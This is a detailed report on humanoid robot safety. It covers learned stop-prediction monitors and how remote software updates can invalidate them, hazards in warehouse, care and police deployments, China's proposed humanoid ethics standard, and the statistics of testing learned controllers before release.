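In the trial, a Unitree G1 took an object from a conveyor cart, walked to a marked area and put it down. The risk was highest while the robot was picking up and putting down the object, and lowest during steady walking. In most of the failed stops in the simulations, the legs stayed still but the upper body hit something while returning to the final posture. The fallback controller had no information about the robot's surroundings, so it moved the arms to the sides even if the conveyor was in the way.

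The monitor can fail to flag a state from which the robot cannot stop, which is the dangerous error, or raise a false alarm about a state from which the robot can stop.

| Test by Sun and colleagues | Unstoppable states passed as stoppable | False alarms among stoppable states |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, after 17 rounds | 12.1% | 5.7% |
| Simulation, α = 0.47 | 0.6% | 38.0% |
| Simulation, α = 0.57 | 18.5% | 1.1% |
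| Simulation, raised floor friction | 25.3% | 8.5% |
| Five new runs on the real G1 | 5.9% | 30.0% |

The rows come from monitors trained on different sets of data, so they show a range and do not describe a single finished product.

The last row looks better than the first because the monitor trained on real runs was more cautious, with 30% false alarms. About 35% of the states in evenly sampled real runs were unstoppable. At that rate, in 1,000 states the monitor would miss about 21 of 350 unstoppable ones and raise about 195 false alarms. Of the roughly 475 states it passed as stoppable, about one in 23 would be unstoppable. The states in this test came from the real G1, but the simulator determined whether a stop would have succeeded. The 5.9% miss rate is therefore measured against simulated outcomes, and the real rate could be higher or lower.

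Moving the threshold α by a tenth changed the rate of dangerous errors from 0.6% to 18.5%. By the paper's definition, a higher α demands more confidence and should make the monitor more cautious, but in the results the lower α made it more cautious. An engineer who followed the definition would therefore adjust the threshold in the wrong direction. The network probably outputs the chance that a stop will fail, since the paper's plot of its output over a full run puts unsafe states on the positive side.

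Catching over 99% of unstoppable states is not enough for a monitor to meet SIL 2, although Sun and colleagues also argue that it is. SIL 2 is a grade on another reliability scale and allows about as many dangerous failures per hour as performance level d. If the robot needs a correct warning about an unstoppable state once an hour, a 0.6% miss rate gives about 6,000 misses in a million hours, where the grade allows fewer than one. The higher grades also require duplicated hardware and controls against design errors, which a classification score does not measure. The 99% figure came from simulation, at a setting where the monitor wrongly flagged more than a third of the stoppable states.

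The floor-friction result comes closest to showing what happens when conditions change after training. This version of the monitor missed 11.2% of the unstoppable states at normal friction and 25.3% on a grippier floor. According to the researchers, feet normally slip a little during an abrupt stop, which uses up some of the forward motion, but when the soles grip, that motion tips the robot over the edge of its foot. Changes in the joints' damping and motor settings made almost no difference.

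### What an update does to the monitor

The monitor learned from the states that one task controller visits and the outcomes of one fallback controller, and a remote update can replace either controller.

Suppose an update to the task controller makes the robot stand 10 centimetres closer to a shelf so that it can reach further in. The fallback controller still moves the arms to the sides, which used to be safe but now drives an elbow into the shelf. The monitor's training data contain no state like this, but its network still outputs a number, with no indication that the number is a guess.

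An update to the fallback controller does more damage than one that only changes which states the robot reaches, because it can change whether a stop succeeds from states that the monitor's training data covers well. If the new version takes a longer step to steady the robot, every label that depended on the shorter step is out of date. The same whole-body controller may balance the robot during both work and stops, in which case retraining it changes both the states and the outcomes.

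In both cases the monitor itself is unchanged, so a check that its file is intact and that it is running would find nothing wrong. In the friction test, the rate of dangerous errors more than doubled, while accuracy on stoppable states fell only from 91.9% to 91.5%, so people watching for extra false alarms would have seen almost no change.

The repair is straightforward in principle. If only the fallback controller changes, the maker can replay the stored states in simulation and relabel them. If the task controller changes, the maker also needs new recordings; Sun and colleagues used 33 real runs for a single task. In both cases the maker has to retrain the monitor and choose α again, since the same threshold on a new network may give a different error rate. A maker using such a monitor would do best to treat the task controller, fallback controller, monitor and threshold as one package,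 and test them together before installing any of them on a robot.

### A monitor meant for any task controller

*Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, October 2026), by a team from Stanford University and Amazon, presents a design that tries to remove half of this dependence. Its monitor is also tied to one fallback controller, which tries to bring the robot to a standstill, but it is trained on a much wider range of states so that it could work with any task controller.

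In the simpler of the two versions, V(x) is the probability that the fallback controller fails to bring the robot to a steady upright stance within three seconds. High values are therefore bad, the opposite of V_stop. The second version replaces the yes-or-no outcome with a measure of how close the robot came to standing still, which gives the network more information to learn from.

States near the limit of what the robot can recover from are hard to find. Placing a simulated robot in random poses doesn't work, because small errors push its feet into the floor and corrupt the simulated physics. Instead, a second trained controller, the explorer, shifts the robot's hips as it walks and pushes its torso with up to 50 newtons to reach states that are unfamiliar to the monitor but not clearly unrecoverable. The fallback controller tries to recover from each one, and the result goes into the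 training data. Thirty rounds of this took about six hours.

The robot recognises unfamiliar states using another network trained to copy the monitor's output. The two networks agree on states like those in the training data and tend to disagree elsewhere, and the robot treats a state as unrecoverable when the disagreement is large. This is the main difference from PRISM when an update arrives. If a new task controller takes the robot into an unfamiliar state, the intended result is an unnecessary stop, which people can see and count.

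Feng and colleagues then let the monitor intervene in simulated walks, with 4,096 trials at each setting. Without pushes, a sound walking controller never triggered it. With the hardest pushes, lasting up to 0.3 seconds, the monitor reduced the share of trials that ended in a fall from 12.2% to 8.9%. The team also tested the controller with heavy sensor noise and blackouts. Even without pushes, this degraded version fell in 35% of trials. With the monitor, which intervened in 93% of trials, it fell in 10.6%. A faulty update might cause a similar jump in the trigger rate, which would be hard to overlook, but nobody has tested this with an actual faulty update.

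Under the hardest pushes, the monitor predicted every fall but could not prevent most of them. On average, the torso hit the ground 0.58 seconds after a confident prediction. A person who started moving at once at 1.6 metres a second would cover 93 centimetres in that time, but the G1 robot is 127 centimetres tall. The warning is more useful to the robot than to the person, because the robot could use it to fall less harmfully.

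### What neither monitor guarantees

Both monitors estimate how likely a stop is to work, but they cannot make it work. Neither paper gives a proven limit on the error in these estimates. Feng and colleagues call theirs uncalibrated, meaning that stops given a 10% chance of failure may actually fail more or less often than that. They demonstrated their monitor on the physical robot but reported no error rates from it. Neither team reports a test with a person moving through the workspace.

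The two also define success differently. Feng and colleagues' version checks only whether the robot ends up standing still, so a robot that hit a worker with its arm while regaining its balance would pass. Sun and colleagues count collisions, but only for one known task in one known place. Both monitors can only call in the fallback controller, whereas a safety filter can alter or block individual commands to the motors. Each monitor can therefore be no better than that controller, and a faulty update to the fallback would affect both.

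Both methods also depend on working motors. With a flat battery or a failed motor drive, the robot cannot use either method to stop, however accurate its predictions are. On the IEEE report's scale, only the level 3 variant that stores energy in the joints and level 4, where the robot is in a posture it can safely collapse from, address this problem.

PRISM's final posture needs power, so by the usual definitions it completes a category 2 stop, which cannot serve as an emergency stop. Even after a successful stop, people have to secure the robot, for instance by attaching it to a support harness, before they switch it off, according to Carnegie Mellon University Robotics Institute's *Knowing Their Limits*. A fallback controller that then made the robot sit or kneel might remove the need for a harness. But the robot would need clear floor behind or in front of it, and the longer movement would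 leave more time for something to go wrong. The maker would also have to label every state again, because the robot may not be able to sit down safely from every state in which it can safely stand still. Sun and colleagues list multi-stage emergency behaviours as future work.

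## What can go wrong in warehouses, care and security work?

The safest way for a robot to stop depends on who is beside it. A warehouse robot is probably right to kneel when a person comes close, but a care robot that kneels while someone is leaning on its arm pulls that person down. A maker may sell one model for both jobs and send every robot the same remote update.

Agility's Digit and a few other robots have a public record in warehouses and factories. Police robots also have one, but it comes mostly from their makers, city governments and state media. Humanoids that give hands-on care have almost none, so the care hazards described below are inferred mainly from physics and from what care involves.

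### Warehouses and factories

Most people near a warehouse robot are healthy adults with some training. They know that the machine can move without warning, and they can step out of its way. They are also in a hurry, carry loads that block their view, and stop noticing a machine they pass many times a day. The robot has to touch boxes, shelves and conveyors but has no reason to touch people, so its designers can treat any contact with a person as a failure.

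Digit mostly carries containers between fixed points. *Humanoid Robots Work Factory Floors*, an article from the online education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how it moves 25-pound (11-kilogram) baskets of parts from a stamping press to a conveyor belt at a South Carolina plant of the German car-parts maker Schaeffler. Each trip takes about a minute, and the robot works two four-hour shifts with a break to recharge. Agility's engineers map the site in advance and define each task by its pickup point, drop-off point and type of object. These robots could not detect people, so they worked behind a plexiglass barrier. Amazon also uses Digit to move goods in warehouses, and in December 2025 Agility announced a partnership with the Latin American online retailer Mercado Libre, according to The Star's *How Agility Robotics uses artificial intelligence* (2025).

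A barrier works the same way whichever software version the robot is running, which is a great advantage for a machine that receives remote updates, but a robot can still fall across it. In McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, Agility's chief executive describes the barriers as about waist high. Digit was 1.75 metres tall at Schaeffler, so it could fall across a barrier one metre high. If it fell stiffly from 65 centimetres away, its head would be about 30 centimetres beyond the barrier. To land entirely on its own side, it would have to stand at least 1.4 metres away. A robot that folded at the waist, or threw its basket as it fell, would reach further. An update that moved the walking route half a metre closer to the barrier to save a few steps could therefore put people on the other side at risk.

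Loads are a second hazard. Digit 5, Agility's newest model, can repeatedly lift 50 pounds (23 kilograms). Dropped from 90 centimetres, that load hits with about 200 joules, the impact that the toecaps of European safety shoes must withstand. Schaeffler's baskets would release half as much. If a later update raised the lifting limit or made the robot carry its loads higher, a dropped load could hit harder than the workers' shoes are tested for.

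Makers have kept humanoids in zones separate from people because the robots can fall and, until recently, could not reliably detect people. Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the robot-vacuum company iRobot, had a close encounter with a falling Digit humanoid and has avoided walking robots since. Ars Technica's *Why iRobot's founder won't go within 10 feet of today's walking robots* reports his view that two-legged walking robots cannot meet many countries' certification requirements for zones shared with people. He expects most useful "humanoids" to roll on wheels. Brooks has a commercial interest because he co-founded a company that makes wheeled warehouse robots, but his argument about falling does not depend on that.

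### What Digit 5 does when a person approaches

Digit 5, which Agility designed to work without a barrier, steps aside, stops or sits down when it detects a person. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which a person comes round a corner and the robot drops to its knees. Agility's chief technology officer, Pras Velagapudi, said the response depends on what sort of human presence the robot detects.

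Robot makers call this "cooperative safety". Agility's chief executive told McKinsey that the robot has to recognise that it is facing a person and not a stone pillar, then power off parts of itself so that it cannot endanger the person. A walking robot has to sit or kneel before it cuts the power to its legs.

Kneeling also takes time. If the robot needs two seconds to kneel, a person walking at 1.6 metres a second covers 3.2 metres in that time, so the robot has to start while the person is at least that far away. At a blind corner, a person may come into view 1.5 metres away and reach the robot in less than a second, before it has finished kneeling. Standing still or stepping back may then be safer, but Agility has not published how the robot chooses among these responses. No published figures show how often it detects people in time.

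The response also takes up working time, which may tempt the maker to weaken it. If each kneel and recovery takes 15 seconds and people pass 60 times an hour, the robot loses a quarter of its working time. The maker could regain most of that time by reducing the reaction distance from 3.2 metres to 2, but the robot would then have only 1.25 seconds to kneel. This would change only one number in the settings, and customers would probably see it as an improvement because their robots would move more boxes.

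Customers are likely to face this choice soon. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, expects humanoids to leave their cages within 18 months and considers the safety standards nowhere near ready. Agility's schedule may have slipped a little. OODA Loop's *Agility Robotics sharpens safety focus* reported that the company was aiming for full commercial availability of cooperatively safe robots in early 2027, but Agility now offers early access to Digit 5 in the first half of that year.

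### Package sorting

Figure's best-known logistics demonstration gives little evidence about robots sharing space with people. Figure live-streamed robots running Helix 02 sorting more than 10,000 packages in a warehouse without human control, according to OECD's *AI-Powered Humanoid Robots Spark Job Loss Concerns in US Logistics Warehouses*, an AI-generated summary. The robots sometimes paused because of errors, and nobody reported any harm. A photograph published by Shenzhen Government Online (2026) shows humanoids also sorting parcels at a China Post centre in Shenzhen in August 2026.

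Sorting parcels at a belt is one of the easier jobs to make safe. The robot stays in one place, so people can keep out of its reach, and a pause only delays the parcels. The same robot might fall if it paused mid-stride while carrying a box down an aisle. The number of parcels a robot has sorted is therefore weak evidence that it can safely do a job that involves walking.

The most dangerous update in a warehouse would be one that makes the robot detect people later or less often. This could happen by accident if, for example, a maker retrained the vision system to recognise a new type of container and the new version missed workers who were bending over or half hidden behind a pallet. Such an error has little effect on people while the robot works behind a barrier. Without the barrier, the robot might not kneel when a worker comes close.

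### Care

People near a care robot may be frail, confused, bedridden or very young. Few have any training, and many cannot object, step aside or reach a stop button. The robot also has to touch them to steady, wash, dress and lift them. Industrial force limits are a poor guide here because ISO/TS 15066, the specification for industrial robots that work beside people, bases its contact limits on tests with healthy adults. An old person's skin can tear and their bones can break under much smaller loads. A separate standard, ISO 13482, covers personal-care robots.

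China's industry ministry says humanoids are rapidly entering home companionship, elderly care, healthcare and childcare, according to HeadTopics' *China Proposes First Mandatory Ethics Rules for Humanoid Robots*. Counterpoint's shipment figures have no category for care, though the service category may include some robots that talk to residents or guide visitors.

**Lifting and transfer.** Moving someone from a bed to a chair strains care workers' backs, so it is an obvious job for a robot. Current humanoids are too weak to do it alone. Digit 5's 23-kilogram load limit is less than half the weight of a frail 50-kilogram adult. Fengxing-001, an 80-kilogram humanoid from the state-owned aircraft maker AVIC, handles loads of up to 15 kilograms and can walk while carrying 20, according to Global Times' *Chinese firms showcase robots’ potential in aviation, security and military applications*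 (2026). Neither robot is designed for care. People are also harder to hold than boxes because they shift their weight and may grab at things when frightened.

A humanoid could instead attach the sling of a patient hoist, and the hoist would carry the person's full weight. The worst error would then be a clip that only looks closed.

Partial help is within reach of today's robots, but may be riskier than it looks. Suppose a 66-kilogram robot holds out a hand to someone getting up from a chair, and the person puts 20 kilograms of their weight on it, half a metre in front of the robot's centre of mass. The combined centre of mass moves forward by

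20 × 0.5 / (66 + 20) ≈ 0.12 metres

which is roughly the distance from the middle of the foot to the toes. The robot has to lean back or take a step to stay upright. If the person suddenly lets go, the robot is leaning too far back and has to correct again, next to someone who is unsteady.

Stopping is also harder than in a warehouse when the robot is supporting a person. If it opens its hand, the person falls, and if it kneels, it pulls them down. If it freezes, the person may be left holding an arm they cannot safely let go of. The minimum-risk condition has to cover both the person and the robot, for example with the person sitting back on the bed and the robot standing clear. Neither of the two monitors that predict whether a G1 can stop safely was trained on a robot supporting a person, so their estimates would not apply.

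An update designed for warehouses could be dangerous in a care home. Suppose a maker updates its robots to pull their arms back faster when something touches them unexpectedly. That protects a warehouse worker who walks into a robot's arm. In a care home, the same update could make the robot pull its arm away from a resident who reaches for it while standing up.

A care robot can misunderstand a request. "Help me up" can mean raising the head of the bed, fetching a walking frame or pulling the person up. A vision-language-action model usually produces some movement for any instruction, including one it has misheard. The simplest safeguard is to have the robot say what it is about to do and wait for confirmation. That works poorly for a person with dementia who agrees to everything, or for someone who cannot hear the question. For actions such as handing over medicine, requiring a nurse's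 approval would be safer.

An update can make these errors rarer on average but more common for the people at greatest risk. Suppose a robot misunderstands 1% of requests from every group of users. A new version reduces this to 0.5% for the 90% of requests that come from people who speak clearly, but raises it to 4% for the 10% from people with slurred speech, for example after a stroke. The overall rate falls from 1% to 0.85%. A maker that looked only at the average would release the update, even though the robot would misunderstand people with slurred speech four times as often.

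People can become emotionally dependent on a robot that talks, remembers their habits and seems to care about them. In June 2026 the Chinese maker UBTech presented companion robots with silicone skin that can reproduce and recognise more than 20 emotional expressions and states. Premium versions cost around $137,000, according to Eastern Eye's *No romance without consent* (2026). In its guidelines, China's science ministry tells developers not to optimise for longer use or deeper attachment, and calls for measures against manipulation and excessive dependence in robots for children, the elderly and disabled people.

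A remote update could make a companion robot more engaging, and nobody would notice a fault, because the robot would work better by the usual measures. An update could also take away something that a lonely person relies on. Eastern Eye reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent removed intimate role-play from some of their chatbots after China barred minors from virtual romantic relationships in companion apps in July 2026. A manufacturer could change a robot's personality just as quickly, and the person living with the robot might experience the change as a loss.

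**Privacy.** A care robot needs cameras and microphones, and it works in bedrooms and bathrooms. If a remote operator takes over when the robot fails, as 1X's employees can, that person may see a resident being washed. An update can also change what the robot records or sends to the maker without changing how it looks or moves, so a resident's consent to one version may not cover the next.

### China's proposed ethics standard

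On 2 December 2026, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology proposed a mandatory national ethics standard for humanoid robots. It is one of nine mandatory standards the ministry plans, according to Stan's *Humanoid robot ethics standard* (2026). The others cover electrical and mechanical safety, chargers, electromagnetic compatibility, cryptography, sensitive personal data, data recording and the management of whole machines. The ministry invited comments from 3 to 9 December.

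The ministry is still consulting on a plan to write the standard, according to the state news agency Xinhua, although several news reports describe the proposal as a set of draft rules. ABC Color's *China prepara límites al "acompañamiento emocional excesivo" de robots humanoides* (2026) gives 18 months for drafting, which would put a finished text in mid-2028 at the earliest. UBTech, Unitree and AgiBot are helping to write it. They know how the robots work, but UBTech also sells companion robots of the kind the standard would restrict.

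According to Xinhua, the standard would require:

- the user's active confirmation before intimate physical contact
- limits on excessive emotional companionship, and a ban on encouraging users to become emotionally dependent
- a one-touch control that turns off the robot's emotional mode
- a continuous indication, while the robot is on, that it is a robot
- informed consent for data collection, automatic protection in private settings, encrypted biometric data and deletion within set time limits
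- a unique identifier for each robot that nobody can alter

Eastern Eye describes a robot that identifies itself at every start and then reminds the user periodically, but Xinhua's wording suggests a constant indication. The final text will have to settle which is required, because a person with dementia may forget a reminder within minutes.

The consent rule addresses a real problem. Nancy Dai, who studies how people interact with AI at City University of Hong Kong, said that intimate contact has been largely absent from people's everyday experience of AI, according to HeadTopics, which compiled its story from other outlets' reports. The rule will be difficult to apply in care. Xinhua's summary does not define intimate contact, which might include washing someone or lifting them out of bed. A robot that had to wait for confirmation each time could not catch a falling resident, since a fall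 takes about a second. Consent given in advance would solve this, but someone would have to decide for residents who cannot give it, and decide again when an update changes how the robot holds people.

Xinhua's summary lists no requirement about remote updates. The identifier would help investigators trace a robot to its maker and operator, but they would also need to know which software version the robot was running at the time of the incident. The planned standards on data recording or whole-machine management might cover that.

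### Security and policing

A patrol robot works among strangers who have had no training, including children, tourists and drunk people. Some will want to film it, and a few will want to knock it over. The robot is there to watch, warn and sometimes block people's way. The consequences of its mistakes depend heavily on whether it is also allowed to touch people.

Robots already do police work in several Chinese cities, and those shown to act alone only watch, gesture and speak. The best documented are 15 SUPCON robots that have worked at busy intersections in Hangzhou, in eastern China, since 1 May 2026. Each is 1.88 metres tall, weighs 98 kilograms and moves on wheels, so falling is less of a hazard than for a walking robot. According to a Reuters report in CP24's *China puts robocops on traffic duty, minus the arrest powers* (2026), they work from 7 a.m. to 6 p.m. and move between preset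 positions without remote control. They warn riders without helmets, pedestrians who cross on red and drivers who stop over the line. Police teams monitor and dispatch them from a central platform.

The traffic robots described in The Next Web's *China's robot traffic police can do almost everything except stop you* (2026) cannot stop anyone. When one detects a violation, it sends a recording to the traffic police, where a person decides what to do. Qazinform's *China deploys AI-powered humanoid robot to assist traffic police* (2026) describes a similar robot in the eastern city of Wuhu, which stands on a traffic island and gestures in time with the lights.

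**Misidentification.** SUPCON says its robots recognise violations with more than 95% accuracy, but nobody has published an independent audit. Even at that accuracy, many warnings could be wrong if violations are rare. If 50 of 1,000 passing riders have no helmet, a system that is right 95% of the time for both groups would flag about 48 of the 50 and about 48 of the 950 who are wearing one. Half of its warnings would be wrong. This does little harm if the result is a polite reminder, but it would matter more if the robot's output led to a fine or a search.

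The published warning counts are hard to reconcile. EHangzhou's *Meet China's first robot traffic police squad* (2026) reports that the Hangzhou squad had issued more than 25,000 warnings in 647.7 hours of service by late June. Those hours equal about 59 days of 11 hours, so they are probably the squad's time on duty, not the sum for its 15 robots. By 20 August, SUPCON put the number of warnings at more than 170,000. The daily rate must have risen more than sixfold, even though the company also credits the robots with reducing monthly cases of some violations by more than 40%. The company may have changed how it counts, or the robots may have become more sensitive. A software update that lowered the detection threshold would have produced such a rise, but whether this happened cannot be determined from the published figures. Reuters could not verify the company's figures.

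Shenzhen's police also want robots to help with drink-driving checks, initial work at accident scenes and evidence collection, according to Shenzhen Daily's *Humanoid robot now running traffic duty in Longgang*. NDTV Profit's *Robots Join China's Police Force* (2026) reports that humanoids about 1.38 metres tall patrol shopping streets beside officers in the city's Bantian area and collect video. It also quotes a social-media post claiming that the area's robots, which include wheeled machines and drones, have detected suspicious behaviour on their own. No published test supports this claim, and suspicious behaviour is much harder to define than a missing helmet.

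**Blocking and touching people.** The available reports on security robots that use force, or are designed to, describe a person in control. Fuxi, a humanoid from the state-owned defence company NORINCO, appeared in August 2026 with a shield and a police baton. According to Global Times' *NORINCO to debut Fuxi special-purpose humanoid robot* (2026), it can identify people and raise alerts on sentry duty, and an operator's movements control it in real time. The Ukrainian site Minfin, citing the Japanese news agency Kyodo, reports that Fuxi can push people back with the shield, that developers trained its movements on data from the armed police, and that it is still in trials. The public demonstrations do not show it deciding on its own to use force.

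Another company, NEXWISE, showed a robot dog with a launcher that fires a restraining net from five to ten metres away. The robot dog identifies the target, and a person controls the launcher remotely. Singapore is developing a remote-controlled humanoid to search the scene after an explosion, and aims to have its first humanoid working beside officers by 2028, according to CNA's *Blast investigations, prison cell searches*. Asharq Al-Awsat's *From Dance Floor to War* reports that Reuters found no evidence of an armed humanoid in an operational Chinese army unit.

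With remote control, a person decides whether the robot pushes, but the physical danger remains. A robot has to lean into a push. If a 90-kilogram robot presses on a shield with 200 newtons at a height of 1.2 metres, its centre of mass has to be about 27 centimetres ahead of the point where its feet press on the floor. If the person in front steps aside, the robot has to take a quick step or fall forward, and in a crowd someone else may be standing where its foot lands. The whole-body controller makes this step because an operator would react too slowly.

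**Crowds.** The Independent's *China deploys country’s first robot police squad* (2026) reports that people went onto the streets and crosswalks to film the Hangzhou robots on their first day. The robots were there partly to keep those crossings clear. A robot can attract a crowd into the road while working as designed, so testing its movements or accuracy would not reveal this hazard.

A shared fault could also stop many robots at once. The Next Web reports that more than 100 driverless taxis from the Chinese company Baidu froze in traffic in Wuhan. A robot on a traffic island would not block the road as a car does, but it could mislead drivers if it froze halfway through a signal. SUPCON expects to have almost 200 robots in service by the end of 2026. If a faulty update disabled all of them overnight, officers would have to replace them at every intersection the next morning.

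**Provocation.** Some people push robots in public, as the customer in the Saratov shop did. A robot whose controller was trained to withstand shoves will step or swing its arms to recover, and may hit the person who pushed it or a bystander.

A robot that is shoved can leave the response to people. At a 2025 police equipment fair in Beijing, a company demonstrated a robot dog that asks people in its way to move. If someone pushes or kicks it, it alerts the command centre, where officers can identify the person by face recognition, track them and speak to them through an intercom, according to People's Daily's *China International Exhibition on Police Equipment kicks off in Beijing*. This avoids a physical reaction from the robot but exposes the person to surveillance, and the system could mistake a stumble for a shove.

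The warehouse safeguard works badly for security robots. If a patrol robot knelt whenever a person came close, anyone could disable it by walking up to it, and a group could keep it kneeling or carry it off. If it moved away instead, a crowd could trap it. Makers of security robots therefore have a reason to make them yield less than warehouse robots do, which would put bystanders at more risk.

**Surveillance.** A robot that looks for missing helmets already films everyone who passes, and an update could add face recognition without any visible change to the robot. An executive at AiMOGA, a robotics company backed by the carmaker Chery, told Reuters that police robots abroad would need certification and would have to comply with data-protection rules because of their cameras and sensors. If a city approved robots that only give traffic warnings, an update that made them identify people would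 change what it had approved.

### The worst failure and the strictest check

The table lists the failure that would matter most in each kind of work and the change that most needs checking before release. These are judgements based on how the robots work, because nearly all the known injuries happened at shows and rehearsals.

| Role | Worst credible failure | Change that needs the strictest check |
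|---|---|---|
| Warehouses and factories | The robot falls on a worker it did not detect in time | Any change to how it detects people or how far away it reacts to them |
| Care | The robot drops, pulls down or falls on a person who is leaning on it | Any change to its grip, balance or stopping behaviour during contact |
| Security | The robot pushes or restrains the wrong person, or falls into a crowd | Any change that lets it touch, block or identify people without a human decision |

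## How is a learned controller tested before release?

Before a maker installs a new learned controller on its robots, it has to find out how often the controller will make them fall, drop things or hit people. In a personal essay, *We know how to build smarter robots*, Kolhar (2026), a test engineer at Figure, argues that listing test cases does not work for robots that learn by trial and error, because they can behave in too many ways. Kolhar recommends running a very large number of randomised trials and setting rules for what the controller must never do.

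Testing usually begins in simulation, moves to a robot in the laboratory and ends with a few supervised robots at a customer's site. Each step is more realistic than the last but allows far fewer trials. Most published measurements come from robot arms fixed to a table, which cannot fall over. The exceptions are a set of laboratory scores and a factory trial with Apollo 2, a humanoid from the American company Apptronik.

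### Simulation with randomised physics

A physics simulator stores the position, speed and mass of every part of the robot and of the objects around it, and calculates how they move and push on each other hundreds of times a second. The controller receives simulated sensor readings and returns motor commands, as it would on a real robot. No simulator matches a real floor or motor exactly, so engineers randomly vary the uncertain quantities between trials, a technique called domain randomisation. One trial might have a friction coefficient of 0.4 and an 8-kilogram box, and the next 0.9, an 11-kilogram box and a shove from the left. If the simulated robot stays upright across the whole range, the real one probably will too, provided the real values lie inside that range.

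Simulation suits tests of balance, shoves and emergency stops because a simulated robot can fall ten thousand times without breaking anything. But if every trial uses a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.4 or higher, the results don't show how the robot will behave on a wet floor at 0.2. Friction can matter a lot. The stop monitor that Sun and colleagues built for the G1 made dangerous errors more than twice as often on a grippier floor.

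Engineers also use domain randomisation to train controllers, and Kolhar wants it to be a core tool for testing them. Using it for both can make test results misleading. *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment*, a post by the chipmaker NVIDIA about its RoboLab test platform, warns that a model tested in the same simulated scenes it was trained in may only have memorised them. A maker that reuses its training ranges for testing has the same problem.

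Some things that a care robot handles all day are also hard to simulate at all. Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, name liquids, soft objects and people, and add that making simulated camera images look real enough can take months.

Hardware-in-the-loop testing comes after simulation and before tests on the whole robot. Engineers connect the robot's real computers or motor drives to a simulated world, which exposes faults such as late messages or an overloaded processor.

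### Learned world models

A learned world model replaces the simulator's equations with a neural network, usually trained on video. Choromanski and colleagues at Google DeepMind adapted the company's video generator, Veo 2, using footage of robots at work. Each test starts with a set of real images from the robot's four cameras. The controller outputs its next movements, the video model generates what the cameras would then record, and the controller responds to those images. A person then watches the eight-second video and marks the attempt as a success or a failure.

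Engineers can edit the starting picture to test how the controller handles hazards without putting anyone at risk. The team used an image editor to add hazards to scenes of a two-armed table-top robot. When told "Quick, grab the red block!", the controller moved the gripper to the block and touched a person's hand. In another scene, it closed a laptop without first removing a pair of scissors. The team then staged both scenes with props, and the real robot made the same mistakes.

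However, in some videos an object suddenly appeared while the gripper was handling another. Contact with small objects remains difficult, and eight seconds is short for a humanoid, which would cover only four metres in that time at half a metre a second. The videos also contain no force data, so they can show that a gripper touched a hand but not whether it pressed hard enough to break a finger.

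A world model can also get physics wrong. Huo, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *One Verdict Is Not Enough*, tested two such models on 506 pairs of videos. Each pair had one physically possible video and one impossible one, such as a solid object passing through a barrier. NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 Nano picked the possible video in 70.6% of the pairs on which it gave a clear verdict. Meta's V-JEPA 2 scored 48.5%, about the same as guessing. The study did not use either model to generate robot tests, but a test environment in which a box can pass through a shelf would miss collisions.

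### How well do simulated results predict real ones?

Researchers check a simulator by running several controllers both in it and on real robots, then comparing the success rates. The Pearson correlation, r, measures how closely the two sets of rates follow a straight line, with 1 as a perfect fit. A second measure, the mean maximum rank violation, penalises a simulator for ranking two controllers in the wrong order. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) explains that the penalty grows with the difference between their real success rates. For example, if controllers A and B succeed 80% and 70% of the time on the real robot but the simulator ranks B first, the violation is 10 percentage points for each. If a third controller is ranked correctly, its violation is zero and the average over the three is about 6.7 points.

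By these measures, simulators have become good at ranking controllers. *RoboWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.989 between a learned world model's scores and real-robot scores for eight controllers, using 100 hours on a single high-end graphics processor. *DREAM* (2026) reconstructs a real workspace in simulation and ranked three controllers correctly on both of its tasks, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.99. With only three controllers, however, unrelated scores would give a correlation of 0.98 or more about one time in 16.

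A simulator that ranks controllers correctly can still misestimate their success rates. In *DREAM*, simulated success was mostly 7 to 14 percentage points below real success. In a study with more than 1,600 real trials, Choromanski and colleagues compared eight versions of a controller and found that a video model ranked them correctly but also underestimated their success. The lowest published error is probably in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), where predictions differed from real success rates by an average of 2.41 percentage points. That is accurate enough to choose between a controller that succeeds 70% of the time and one that succeeds 80%, but far too coarse to show whether a dangerous failure happens once in 100 attempts or once in 10,000.

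*ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested controllers on a simulated arm and a real one of the same type. Success rates in simulation and reality correlated at 0.91, but rates of safety violations correlated at only 0.09. In this study, then, a maker could have used the simulator to find the controller that did the job best, but hardly to find the one that broke fewer safety rules. The simulated scenes matched the real ones only approximately, and spilling or toppling something probably depends on small details of contact that the simulator gets wrong.

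### How many clean trials are enough?

Trials on the real robot don't rely on simulated physics, but they take staff time and can damage the machine, so developers run few of them. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports DeepMind's laboratory scores for Apollo from July 2026. The robot picked up objects from a shelf in 76.3% of attempts, from a table in 68.4% and from the floor in 45.7%. With a five-fingered hand, it unscrewed a light bulb in 92% of attempts but screwed in a bulb in only 36%. It tied a rubbish bag in 44%, closed a zip bag in 40% and completed a dustpan task in 32%.

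The five hand scores are all multiples of 4%, which suggests 25 attempts per task. If so, the 32% for the dustpan means 8 successes in 25, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 54%. NVIDIA's researchers give a similar example. With 90% success over 70 trials, the 95% confidence interval runs from 80.5% to 95.9%, and it takes 1,030 trials to narrow it to between 88.0% and 91.8%. They say most published comparisons use too few trials to tell two controllers apart.

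For dangerous failures, the usual result is none at all, and engineers need to know what that proves. If a failure has probability p in each trial, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%, because with any higher failure rate a clean run would be less likely than that:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Clean trials | Failure rate still possible |
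|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Even the last row is weak evidence for a busy robot. At Schaeffler's plant, Digit makes about one trip a minute for eight hours a day, or about 480 trips. A failure rate of 0.1% would allow about one failure every two days. A single failure in 300 trials raises the bound from 1.0% to about 1.6%. Fixing the fault doesn't bring the bound back to 1.0%, because the earlier trials tested the unfixed version.

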